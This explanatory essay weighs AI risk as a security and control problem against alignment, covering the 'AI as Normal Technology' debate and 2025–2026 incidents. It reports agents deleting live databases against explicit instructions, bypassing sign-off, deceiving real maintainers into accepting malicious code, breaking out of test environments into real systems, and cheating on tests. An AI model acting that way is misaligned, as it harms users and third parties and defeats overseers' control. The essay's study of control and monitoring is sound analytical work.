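# Advanced AI Risk as a Security and Control Problem

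## What does it mean to treat AI risk as a security problem?

The security framing of AI risk is the view that the dangers of AI are best understood and reduced as problems of security and control, whatever an AI system's own goals are. Its supporters look first at which files, accounts, networks and machines a system can reach, and they favour access restrictions, cryptography and monitoring. Researchers in an older tradition start with what the system is trying to do and work on getting its goals right. Both approaches often help explain the same incident. Their supporters disagree about which deserves more effort now and how well either will work as AI becomes more capable.

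Alignment means making an AI system's own goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. An aligned coding assistant that is told to leave the customer records alone does so. A misaligned system pursues something its developers or users did not intend and would not approve of. Control means limits on what a system can do that work from outside the model and do not depend on its goals, as when a database rejects every deletion request from the assistant's account. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. For example, an agent asked to repair a booking page reads the code, edits it, runs it and tries again. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards, so a thief who copies them has a version that the developer cannot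 switch off. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, as when a customer-service system that earns points for closing complaints closes them without answering.

### The deletion at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted the database and the backups in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway's chief executive helped restore some of the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database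 in 9 Seconds* (2026). Most of the public detail comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, an interested party who posted a long account on X.

Why the agent chose to delete the database is an alignment question. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. In an explanation it produced afterwards, summarised in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent said it had guessed when it should have checked. That is weak evidence, because a language model can write a fluent confession whether or not it matches the process that led to the act. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's public incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production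 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to a misread routine task. Nothing in the reports suggests a wish to harm PocketOS, but they don't establish whether the agent misjudged what the command would do or gave finishing the job more weight than the instruction.

The security question is why the agent was able to do it, and Crane himself gave this more weight. According to TechSpot, Railway's interface let one request wipe a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The agent had been working in staging, a test copy of the system, but the access tokens (digital keys that prove what a program may do) carried broad permissions that let the agent reach the live system too. Such broad access violates the security rule of least privilege, which gives a program or person only the access their task requires.

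Either better training for the agent or a narrower token would have saved the database that day. But better training alone would have left an unrestricted token that the next agent, a careless employee or a thief could misuse. If only the token had been narrowed, the agent could still guess in another system where its job does require the power to delete.

An earlier case shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of repair. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" declared by its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The freeze evidently left the agent's access in place, so it could work only if the agent complied. Withdrawing the agent's permission to change the data would have worked whether or not it complied.

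### Assets, adversaries and boundaries

A security engineer describes a danger by naming first the asset, which is the thing worth protecting, then the adversary who might steal, damage or misuse it, and then the boundary between them, where the system checks who is asking and what they may do. A threat model combines these by stating what is to be protected, from whom, and what that adversary can do. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses a similar scheme of asset, adversary and vulnerability, where a vulnerability is a weakness the adversary can exploit. At PocketOS, the asset was the customers' reservations and records, the boundary that mattered was between staging and the live system, and the vulnerability was the broad tokens.

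The engineer's method is to ask what would happen if there were an adversary, so it applies here even though, strictly, there was none. For this database, there are three possible adversaries.

An outsider must first gain access, perhaps by stealing an access token. If the organization uses an AI agent, the outsider can instead try prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. An insider, such as an employee with a grudge, already has a valid token and knows where the backups are. Insiders need access to do their jobs, so security engineers limit how much any one person can do alone and keep a record of what each person does.

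The remaining candidate is the AI itself. Like the employee, it works inside the boundary with valid credentials, and Railway could receive an identical request in all three cases. A token without deletion rights would block the request each time. The security framing is attractive mainly because the defender does not need to determine the model's goals.

Treating AI risk as a security problem means treating the AI as a possible adversary. An engineer can do this without believing that it is one, much as a bank requires two signatures without believing that its clerks are thieves. Whether the AI is an adversary, and how persistently it would look for a way around its controls, depends on how its training turned out, which is a question about alignment. A defender who is sure the AI is well aligned can use looser controls, but one who has no idea must build for the worst case.

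### How researchers separate safety from security

Research papers distinguish between safety and security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early systematic account of the distinction. Safety work aims to prevent a system from harming the world around it, and security work aims to protect the system from malicious outsiders. Safety has mostly concerned accidents, and security has mostly concerned attacks. The split is older than AI. Qi, Huang and colleagues point out that negotiators and treaties handled nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and that information sharing and law then developed differently for each.

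A year later, Lin and colleagues distinguished safety from security by intent alone. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks. They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the receiver recomputes to check whether noise has corrupted the message. A checksum doesn't protect against a deliberate forger, who can compute a new one for the altered text. To guard against forgery, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key, so that the forger can't produce a valid one.

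Qi and colleagues express the same difference mathematically. Let H(d, x) be the harm when design d meets situation x. To guard against accidents, a designer chooses d to make the average of H small over the situations that normally arise. To guard against attackers, the designer has to make the largest value of H small, because an attacker picks x and adapts to d. A flaw that appears in one request in a million barely changes the average, but an attacker who knows about it will send that request every time.

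This matters for agents because either calculation can apply to the same agent. If the agent is only making a mistake, the average is the right measure, and a confirmation prompt that the agent had to answer itself might well have caught the mistake at PocketOS. The same prompt would not stop an agent that was intent on deletion.

Both schemes classify the PocketOS deletion as a safety failure. Under the intent-based scheme, this is because nobody attacked anything. Under the 2024 scheme, it is because the agent damaged its surroundings and nobody tampered with the agent. Yet the obvious fixes, tokens with narrower permissions and separate backups, are ordinary security practice. The security framing is therefore best read as a claim about remedies. It uses tools developed against attackers to address failures that the literature largely classifies as safety problems.

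Sorting failures by intent also works less well when the AI itself may be the adversary. Lin and colleagues list only human adversaries, namely hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders, and they place misaligned objectives under safety even for systems with superhuman abilities. But operators would have to treat an AI that worked steadily against them as an attacker, however it was classified. Lin and colleagues do stress that safety and security failures can cause each other. Someone who hijacks a self-driving car can crash it, and an overly trusting model is easier to manipulate by prompt injection.

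Outside these papers, people use "safety" and "security" more loosely. Qi and colleagues found that some researchers count security problems as part of safety, while others count safety problems as part of security. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports that experts agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, but not on what safety means.

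### The change of official language in 2025

Governments began to drop the word "safety" in 2025. On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had set it up in 2023 to study advanced AI. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. It said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

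Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) maintained that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But when Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute, Sunak said it would cover all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that earlier remit, along with an objection from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, that the change left a range of harms unaddressed. Kyle answered that other programmes in the department dealt with bias.

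The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised a different objection. It read the new remit as covering only harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about who flies an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane works. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" would clear AI for military use before it was ready. The Center for Data Innovation, which wanted the institute to promote AI adoption, thought the rebranding achieved little because the institute had always focused on extreme risks.

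The fear about the malfunctioning aeroplane, at least, did not come true in Britain. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* then included autonomous systems among its subjects, with the aim that such systems either do not attempt to cause a catastrophe (alignment) or are unable to (control). The institute kept a team for each. Its *UK AISI's Alignment Team* states that "No known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work.

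The American name change moved further from the old vocabulary. In June 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Lutnick also complained of regulation "under the guise of national security", so the change did not simply replace safety with security. Carvao (2025) read the change as a turn towards speed and competitiveness. In December the international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

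In late 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20, based on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

These official uses of "security" mostly refer to certain kinds of harm (weapons, crime, attacks on the state), whereas the security framing is a view about how to manage AI risk. A government can adopt the word and still fund alignment research, as Britain did, and a company can restrict its agents without any interest in national security.

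### Three claims that often run together

People who say that AI risk is a security problem may mean any of three things.

The historical claim is that most AI failures so far have been security failures. Testing it requires sorting the recorded incidents, and the result depends on the sorting rule. The PocketOS incident counts as a security failure if the rule is whether ordinary access restrictions would have stopped it, but not if the rule is whether somebody attacked. Some cases are harder to classify, such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

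The priority claim is that the next researcher or the next million pounds should go to security. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting security before alignment. A long list of security failures supports their case but doesn't prove it. If companies were already fixing their access tokens and backups as fast as they could, extra money might do more good elsewhere. Conversely, the priority claim could hold even if most failures began with a model's bad choices, as long as people knew how to restrict an access token but not how to train those choices away.

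The sufficiency claim is that security is enough to prevent catastrophe. It is much stronger than the other two claims, and someone can accept them and reject it. Past incidents cannot establish it, because it concerns systems more capable than any in the record. The AI Security Institute's position in November 2026 also gives it little support. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The warning covers safety techniques in general, so it doesn't support relying on alignment alone either.

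## What is the argument for putting security before alignment?

The fullest case for putting security first is *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over several decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They set out to describe a worldview, so the steps of their argument lie scattered through the essay. In order, and put as strongly as the text allows, they are:

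1. AI will go on becoming more capable, perhaps indefinitely.
2. An AI can cause a catastrophe only if it has a great deal of power, meaning the ability to change the world around it.
3. People can keep even very capable AI from gaining that much power, because they decide what it can reach and will have AI tools of their own to guard it with.
4. Alignment cannot be the main defence against misuse. A model often lacks the information that would show whether a request is harmful, and giving it that information would create new security weaknesses.
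5. Controls outside the model help against criminal users, honest mistakes and misaligned AI alike, and engineers already know many of them.

If all five hold, the main defences belong outside the model. That alone doesn't settle where additional funding should go. Narayanan and Kapoor took up that question in September 2026, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their test environments.

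### Capability, power and loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor object to placing animals, people and future machines on a single scale of intelligence, as writers who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work) often do. They think the scale is ill-defined and measures the wrong thing. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Safety work should therefore track how much a system can change the world around it.

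The argument divides the worry about advanced AI into two steps. As AI becomes more capable, it may gain power, and as it gains power, people may lose control, meaning they can no longer reliably stop or correct it. Suppose an AI could run a national electricity grid better than the present staff. The operators could block the first step by keeping the switches out of its reach, or by letting it work a few of them within fixed limits. They could block the second by making sure the AI's goals matched theirs before handing over the switches.

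People who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that humans can keep a highly capable AI from gaining power. They think a system that can outthink its keepers will find a way to take control, so they focus on alignment, which means giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from becoming that powerful than rely on a powerful AI to behave well.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the other side doesn't fit everyone on it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably mean human extinction. They don't think AI ability will stop at the human level, and they expect a superintelligent AI to pursue the wrong goals. But they don't trust alignment research to fix this in time, so they ask for "a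 sufficiently aggressive policy response", which in effect means stopping anyone from building such a system. That would prevent even the first step in the chain. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider this option because they assume capability will keep rising.

They think people can block the first step partly because of how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a system has to do well at less important decisions before a firm lets it make consequential ones. They apply this to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources to make more. If a robot that literal were sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Market pressure also helps,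 because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and regulators can deal with the cases that the market misses.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with unaided people, since the people guarding an advanced AI would have AI too. They expect these people to keep up with it in almost everything that matters, including forecasting and persuasion. When a task requires superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

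An AI might pass its early tests through deception. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to look for deception, and if they miss it, the barriers outside the model are still in place. Their essay leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis.

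### Why refusals are a weak defence against misuse

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many people see this as the main protection against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will always be brittle, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone's password or money. The attacker might scan social media, pick out employees who have posted personal details, write each of them a tailored message, and then use the passwords that come back. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. The first three could all belong to an ordinary marketing campaign, though the claim is an overstatement for the last. Only the attacker's own software contains the plan that connects the tasks, so a model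 asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish phishing from marketing.

Giving the model more context could help it judge requests, but would also increase the damage an attacker could do by hijacking it. Suppose a company's assistant is asked to write an email asking staff to confirm their bank details. To judge the request, the assistant might need information about who is asking, what that person does, and what they have been writing to colleagues. The company would then have to open its staff directory and mailboxes to a system that only drafts emails. That breaks the rule of least privilege, and anyone who hijacked the assistant, for example by prompt injection, could use it to extract all that private information.

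Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences placed where attacks do their damage. Against phishing, these are filters that scan incoming mail, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and trained staff. Against biological weapons, they would screen attempts to obtain what is needed to make them. They add that refusals can hurt defenders. Google, for instance, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to expose its bugs. A model that won't look for software flaws can't help the people who maintain critical systems find them, while determined attackers can train their own models. They still see some use for alignment, which has made chatbots less offensive and biased and deters casual wrongdoers.

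This argument is strong for misuse but weaker for misalignment. In the phishing case, a human attacker hides the plan from the model. When an agent itself does something that nobody asked for, there may be no hidden plan or missing fact. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was breaking an explicit instruction. It is not clear that more context would have helped, but better alignment might have. Narayanan and Kapoor connect misuse to misalignment differently, by claiming that the same outer defences work against both. That is plausible for an agent that runs into a defence by accident, but less certain for one that looks for a way around it.

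### Between trusting the model and approving every step

Most of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fall between leaving every safety decision to a well-aligned model and having a person review and approve each action. They see a small role for both extremes. They expect approval of every action to fail in practice, because either the reviewer starts approving everything unread or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. Many of the intermediate controls come from older fields, such as system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent accidents in complex systems.

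| Control | Field | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Several | Assessors check the system before release, at intervals afterwards, or both |
| Monitoring | Several | Operators watch the running system and step in when it departs from expected behaviour |
| Fail-safe | System safety | A system that malfunctions falls back on a safe rule or action |
| Circuit breaker | System safety | Operations stop automatically when a measurement passes a set limit |
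| Redundancy | System safety | Critical components have substitutes |
| Least privilege and access controls | Cybersecurity | The system can reach only the data and tools that its task requires |
| Formal verification | Computer science | A mathematical proof shows that code does what its specification says |
| Reversible actions | Human-computer interaction | People can undo the changes that the system makes |
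| AI judge | AI safety research | A language model assesses whether a proposed action is safe |
| Learned escalation | AI safety research | The system passes a decision to a person when it is unsure or the stakes are high |
| Visible activity | AI safety research | People can see and understand what an agent is doing |
| Layered oversight | AI safety research | Simpler, more reliable AI systems supervise more capable, less reliable ones |

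Reversible deletions, for instance, would have spared PocketOS most of its long outage.

An access restriction works whatever the agent's goals are, but the methods in the last four rows need at least one model that behaves as intended. An AI judge works only if it is honest and competent, and learned escalation works only if the agent recognises that it is unsure and reports it. Using simple systems to supervise capable ones is meant to reduce this need, since a simple system is easier to check, but someone still has to check it. A defence built from the whole table would therefore still partly depend on alignment.

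### The revision of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and reports of similar incidents followed. These events were a hard test of the argument for putting security before alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, where they revised some of their earlier claims and offered a middle ground between security practitioners and AI safety researchers. A year before, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they had explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of people who expect superintelligence soon.

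They concede that in 2025 they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to the risks that arise while a company is still developing and evaluating a model. They also concede that they underplayed how uneven AI progress is, which led them to underestimate how fast it could be in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

The first two concessions weaken the argument about adoption. In the paperclip story, the robot misbehaves in an early, unimportant test and its owners redesign it. But OpenAI's agents harmed another company during such a test. A test protects the public only if the people running it contain it properly, and Kapoor and Narayanan assumed they would.

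They also say that control is not a solved problem. In their view, known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but applying "30-year-old security methods" isn't enough for agents that keep improving. They think control will keep pace only if companies and governments invest in it, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that it can. This is more guarded than their 2025 claim that staying in control would need no technical breakthroughs. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, calls that earlier claim "deeply wrong" but allows that many of their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

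Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents are mainly a security problem. They object to treating a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, and would rather identify specific dangers and build defences against each. They put cyberattacks first because an agent can carry them out without human help, and they now think it plausible that better agents will give attackers the advantage over defenders. Biological and military risks need their own defences. They also see support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, since the agents' bad behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding their traces. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because any agent that hid its traces well would be missing from the record.

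They claim that an extra investment in control is likely to achieve more than the same investment in alignment, which is the premise that the 2025 argument lacked. They support this by observing that companies had useful control techniques and didn't use them. They want money and effort to go to research on controlling more capable agents, to turning existing research into tools that companies can use, and to changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

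The observation supports the last two better than the first. If good techniques lie unused, a company should spend its next month of engineering time putting them in place. But that doesn't mean a research funder should choose a control project over an alignment one, because unused techniques suggest poor management and weak incentives more than a shortage of research. A better basis for funding research is which field has the larger gaps. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds that the literature on loss of control deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention, and has little on what to do once control is gone. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they could not regain it at all, and argues that the second kind calls for investment in resilience beforehand. That supports spending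 more outside alignment, although much of the money would go to recovery.

### The practitioners' plainer view

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, many people who work in security draw a simpler lesson from the same incidents. These practitioners think AI companies failed to take basic precautions, and they don't believe AI has reached a new milestone in hacking.

David Sancho, a threat researcher at the security company TrendAI, makes this argument in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (2026). Sancho writes that the OpenAI and Anthropic models pursued the objectives they had been given, without developing malicious intent, and that the environments meant to contain them were less reliable than their builders expected. Sancho concludes that security teams should ask what an agent can reach, what permissions it has and how quickly someone can interrupt it. Sancho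 recommends familiar measures, including least privilege, network segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't move freely into the others) and defence in depth (using several barriers in case one fails).

The lack of malice is weaker evidence against misalignment than Sancho suggests. By Sancho's own account, OpenAI's model seems to have recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle to finishing its task. That can be misalignment without ill will, just as a contractor might knock down a neighbour's wall to finish an extension on time without bearing the neighbour a grudge.

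Rob T. Lee, another security specialist, concedes more to the other side. In *Secure What Is Already Here* (2026), Lee compares AI safety to teaching a teenager the rules of the road, and cybersecurity to making sure the brakes and seatbelts work, and says AI security needs both. But Lee doesn't think it is security people's job to predict whether humanity will exist in five years. When a model escapes from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, Lee calls it "an incident to investigate, not a personality quirk to study". Lee says investigators should establish a timeline, preserve the evidence, contain the damage and assess the harm.

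Lee applies the same method to a scenario in which AI seizes the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. In 2016 the Mirai botnet used other people's cameras and video recorders to make Twitter, Reddit and Netflix unreachable for most of a day. An AI botnet would need far more computing. If it ran on a commercial model, the provider could see the usage and cut it off. If it ran on a model with freely available weights, someone would have to pay for the chips and electricity. This is a useful way to test a frightening scenario, but it assumes that the attacker pays for the computing. Mirai's operators didn't pay for the devices they hijacked, and Lee notes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own infrastructure.

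The practitioners and Kapoor and Narayanan both blame the companies and recommend tighter controls. But the practitioners' claim is that companies skipped known precautions, which a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could also accept. Kapoor and Narayanan also predict that control can keep up with AI as it improves, and better habits alone won't make that true. Verma (2026) points out in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

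### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most direct answer to the 2025 essay. It challenges six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

Its forecasters agree that control belongs in any safety plan. In their own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. But they think control suits the early stages, when AI is close to human level, and is mainly valuable for giving people time to find better solutions. They accept that such controls might work indefinitely if AI never got much further. But they think that at some point in the next two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself, with each generation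 speeding up the research that produces the next, until calculations about what AI can't do no longer hold.

The AI Futures Project explains the difference by comparing cybersecurity with espionage. Ordinary cybersecurity can rely on three assumptions. The defender knows which parts of the system are friendly, such as the spam filter. Attackers have limited resources to spend on any one victim. And the law remains in force, so a thief can evade it for a while but can't abolish it. An intelligence agency such as the CIA can't assume any of this about a hostile state. However secure its computers are, it still worries constantly about whether its own staff are working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent adversary would be more like the hostile state, and that it is better not to have such an adversary in the first place.

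The analogy shows why loyalty matters, but it also shows how far control can go. Intelligence agencies can't reliably read their employees' minds, so they give each one access only to what the job requires and watch for unusual behaviour. They sometimes employ traitors, and mostly survive them. But they have never had to deal with an employee far more capable than the whole agency. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith identifies the same difficulty in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025). He separates control over what an AI wants from control over the options open to it, and says the central problem for restricting options is that an advanced AI might use strategies that humans couldn't have come up with.

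The AI Futures Project also disputes the idea that cautious organisations will decide how much power AI gets. Narayanan and Kapoor drew their examples of slow adoption from areas such as hospitals and criminal justice. The forecasters reply that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that the most important of these are governments, armed forces and AI companies, which face little regulation and have strong reasons to use their latest models immediately. Events have supported the forecasters on this point, since Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in September 2026 that they had neglected risks inside AI companies.

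Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to hit or miss, and better measurements could settle which. They argue that nuclear war is different because its probability reflects how unpredictable the future is. The AI Futures Project doubts that the distinction is so clear, since two groups of skilled forecasters have given estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differ by a factor of ten. Its more important objection is that predictions of a global pandemic in early March 2020 also depended on unproven assumptions, and people who waited for proof prepared too late. Narayanan and Kapoor never recommend ignoring speculative risks, and the AI Futures Project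 admits that it is inferring that recommendation from the text. But the label does make it easier to put alignment second, and uncertainty about whether a risk is real is a poor reason to act as if it isn't.

### Where the two sides part

The AI Futures Project agrees with the first premise, that AI will keep becoming more capable, but expects this to happen much faster. Its forecasters find it unhelpful to talk about power instead of intelligence, though they doubt that much depends on it. They don't dispute that refusals are a weak defence against phishing, and they accept that outside controls work on AI near the human level.

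They reject the third premise, that people can keep very capable AI from gaining dangerous power. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption behind that doubt, that AI will become far more capable than people who use AI themselves. Most of the remaining disagreement follows from this question. Outside controls will keep working if guards equipped with AI can keep up, and alignment can then remain one defence among many. Otherwise, those controls will eventually fail against an AI that tries to get past them, and its goals will determine what happens next.

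The incidents of 2026 show that companies can leave known controls unused, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about how companies behave. The incidents don't show whether good controls work, because by their account good controls weren't in place.

The two camps can agree on a good deal for the next few years. In November 2025 they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. According to an AI-generated abstract, the essay argues that safety can't rest on model training alone, and recommends independent audits and keeping AI from running critical systems by itself. Whether the next pound should go to control or to alignment depends heavily on timing. If control will work for decades, it makes sense to fix the broad access tokens first. If it may stop working within a few years, alignment research has to start well before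 anyone needs the results, and the time gained through control is worth little unless somebody uses it for that research.

A government can pay for both kinds of research, but it can't both release a model's weights and keep them secret. Narayanan and Kapoor would make society more resilient by spreading capable AI widely, including through openly released models, so that defenders everywhere have it and no company or state holds too much power. They acknowledge that if uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, this policy risks releasing it. Keeping advanced AI closely guarded and in few hands might contain a superintelligence, but it would create the concentration of power that they fear most.

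## Which recorded AI failures were security failures?

Two questions can help sort incidents to test the claim that most AI failures so far have been security failures. Would an ordinary security control have stopped the incident? Did the model do something its user had not asked for and would have forbidden? Both answers can be yes, though people often argue as if a yes to one meant a no to the other.

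In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down in one region. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls—not AI", and a spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account, in which Kiro was fixing a bug, inherited the engineer's access, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took the service offline for about thirteen hours. If this account is right, both the access controls and the AI failed, since the broad permissions explain how Kiro could take the service down but not why it did.

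A control counts as ordinary here only if engineers commonly used it before AI agents existed and the agent could still have done its job under it. Without these conditions, someone could always name a restriction in hindsight that would have prevented the harm, such as switching the agent off. The answer to the question about the user's wishes doesn't depend on the model's motives, so it is yes for an agent that falls for an attacker's hidden instructions, even if the agent was only tricked.

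| | The model did something its user had not asked for and would have forbidden | The model did what its user asked |
|---|---|---|
| **An ordinary control would have stopped it** | Agents delete live data at PocketOS and Replit; Kiro takes down an Amazon service; agents in a British government test target real people; hidden instructions steer a coding assistant; Claude Opus 4.7 keeps attacking a company it knows is real | A customer runs hostile code on an agent-building platform; a Claude research model breaks into a real system that it takes for a simulation |
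| **No ordinary control would have stopped it** | A support chatbot invents a company policy; a consultancy's report contains made-up research; agents cheat on tests | A 14-year-old dies after a relationship with a companion chatbot |

### Failures that an ordinary control would have stopped

The PocketOS deletion was a security failure because the access token the agent used was overly broad. According to Techzine, the token was meant for a limited function, and the agent used it while trying to fix a credentials problem on its own.

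Experimental evidence suggests that keeping test data apart from live data, a practice much older than AI agents, could have prevented the Replit deletion. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident offline. They asked current models to fix a bug in a demo application whose tests used the same database as the live site. In about half of the sessions, the agent ran the tests to check its work and wiped the live records. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived in all 15 sessions.

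A more alarming case occurred at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models did a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

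These agents reached the internet without breaking out of a sandbox, because AISI had given them open access so that they could download tools. The exercise had no live monitoring. By the time of the report, AISI was using finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so a suitable control existed. But the missing control doesn't explain why the agents used deception that nobody had asked for. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI still can't say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

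After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had asked its Claude models to break into simulated networks and find a hidden piece of data. It told them they had no internet access and set no limits on where to look. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations.

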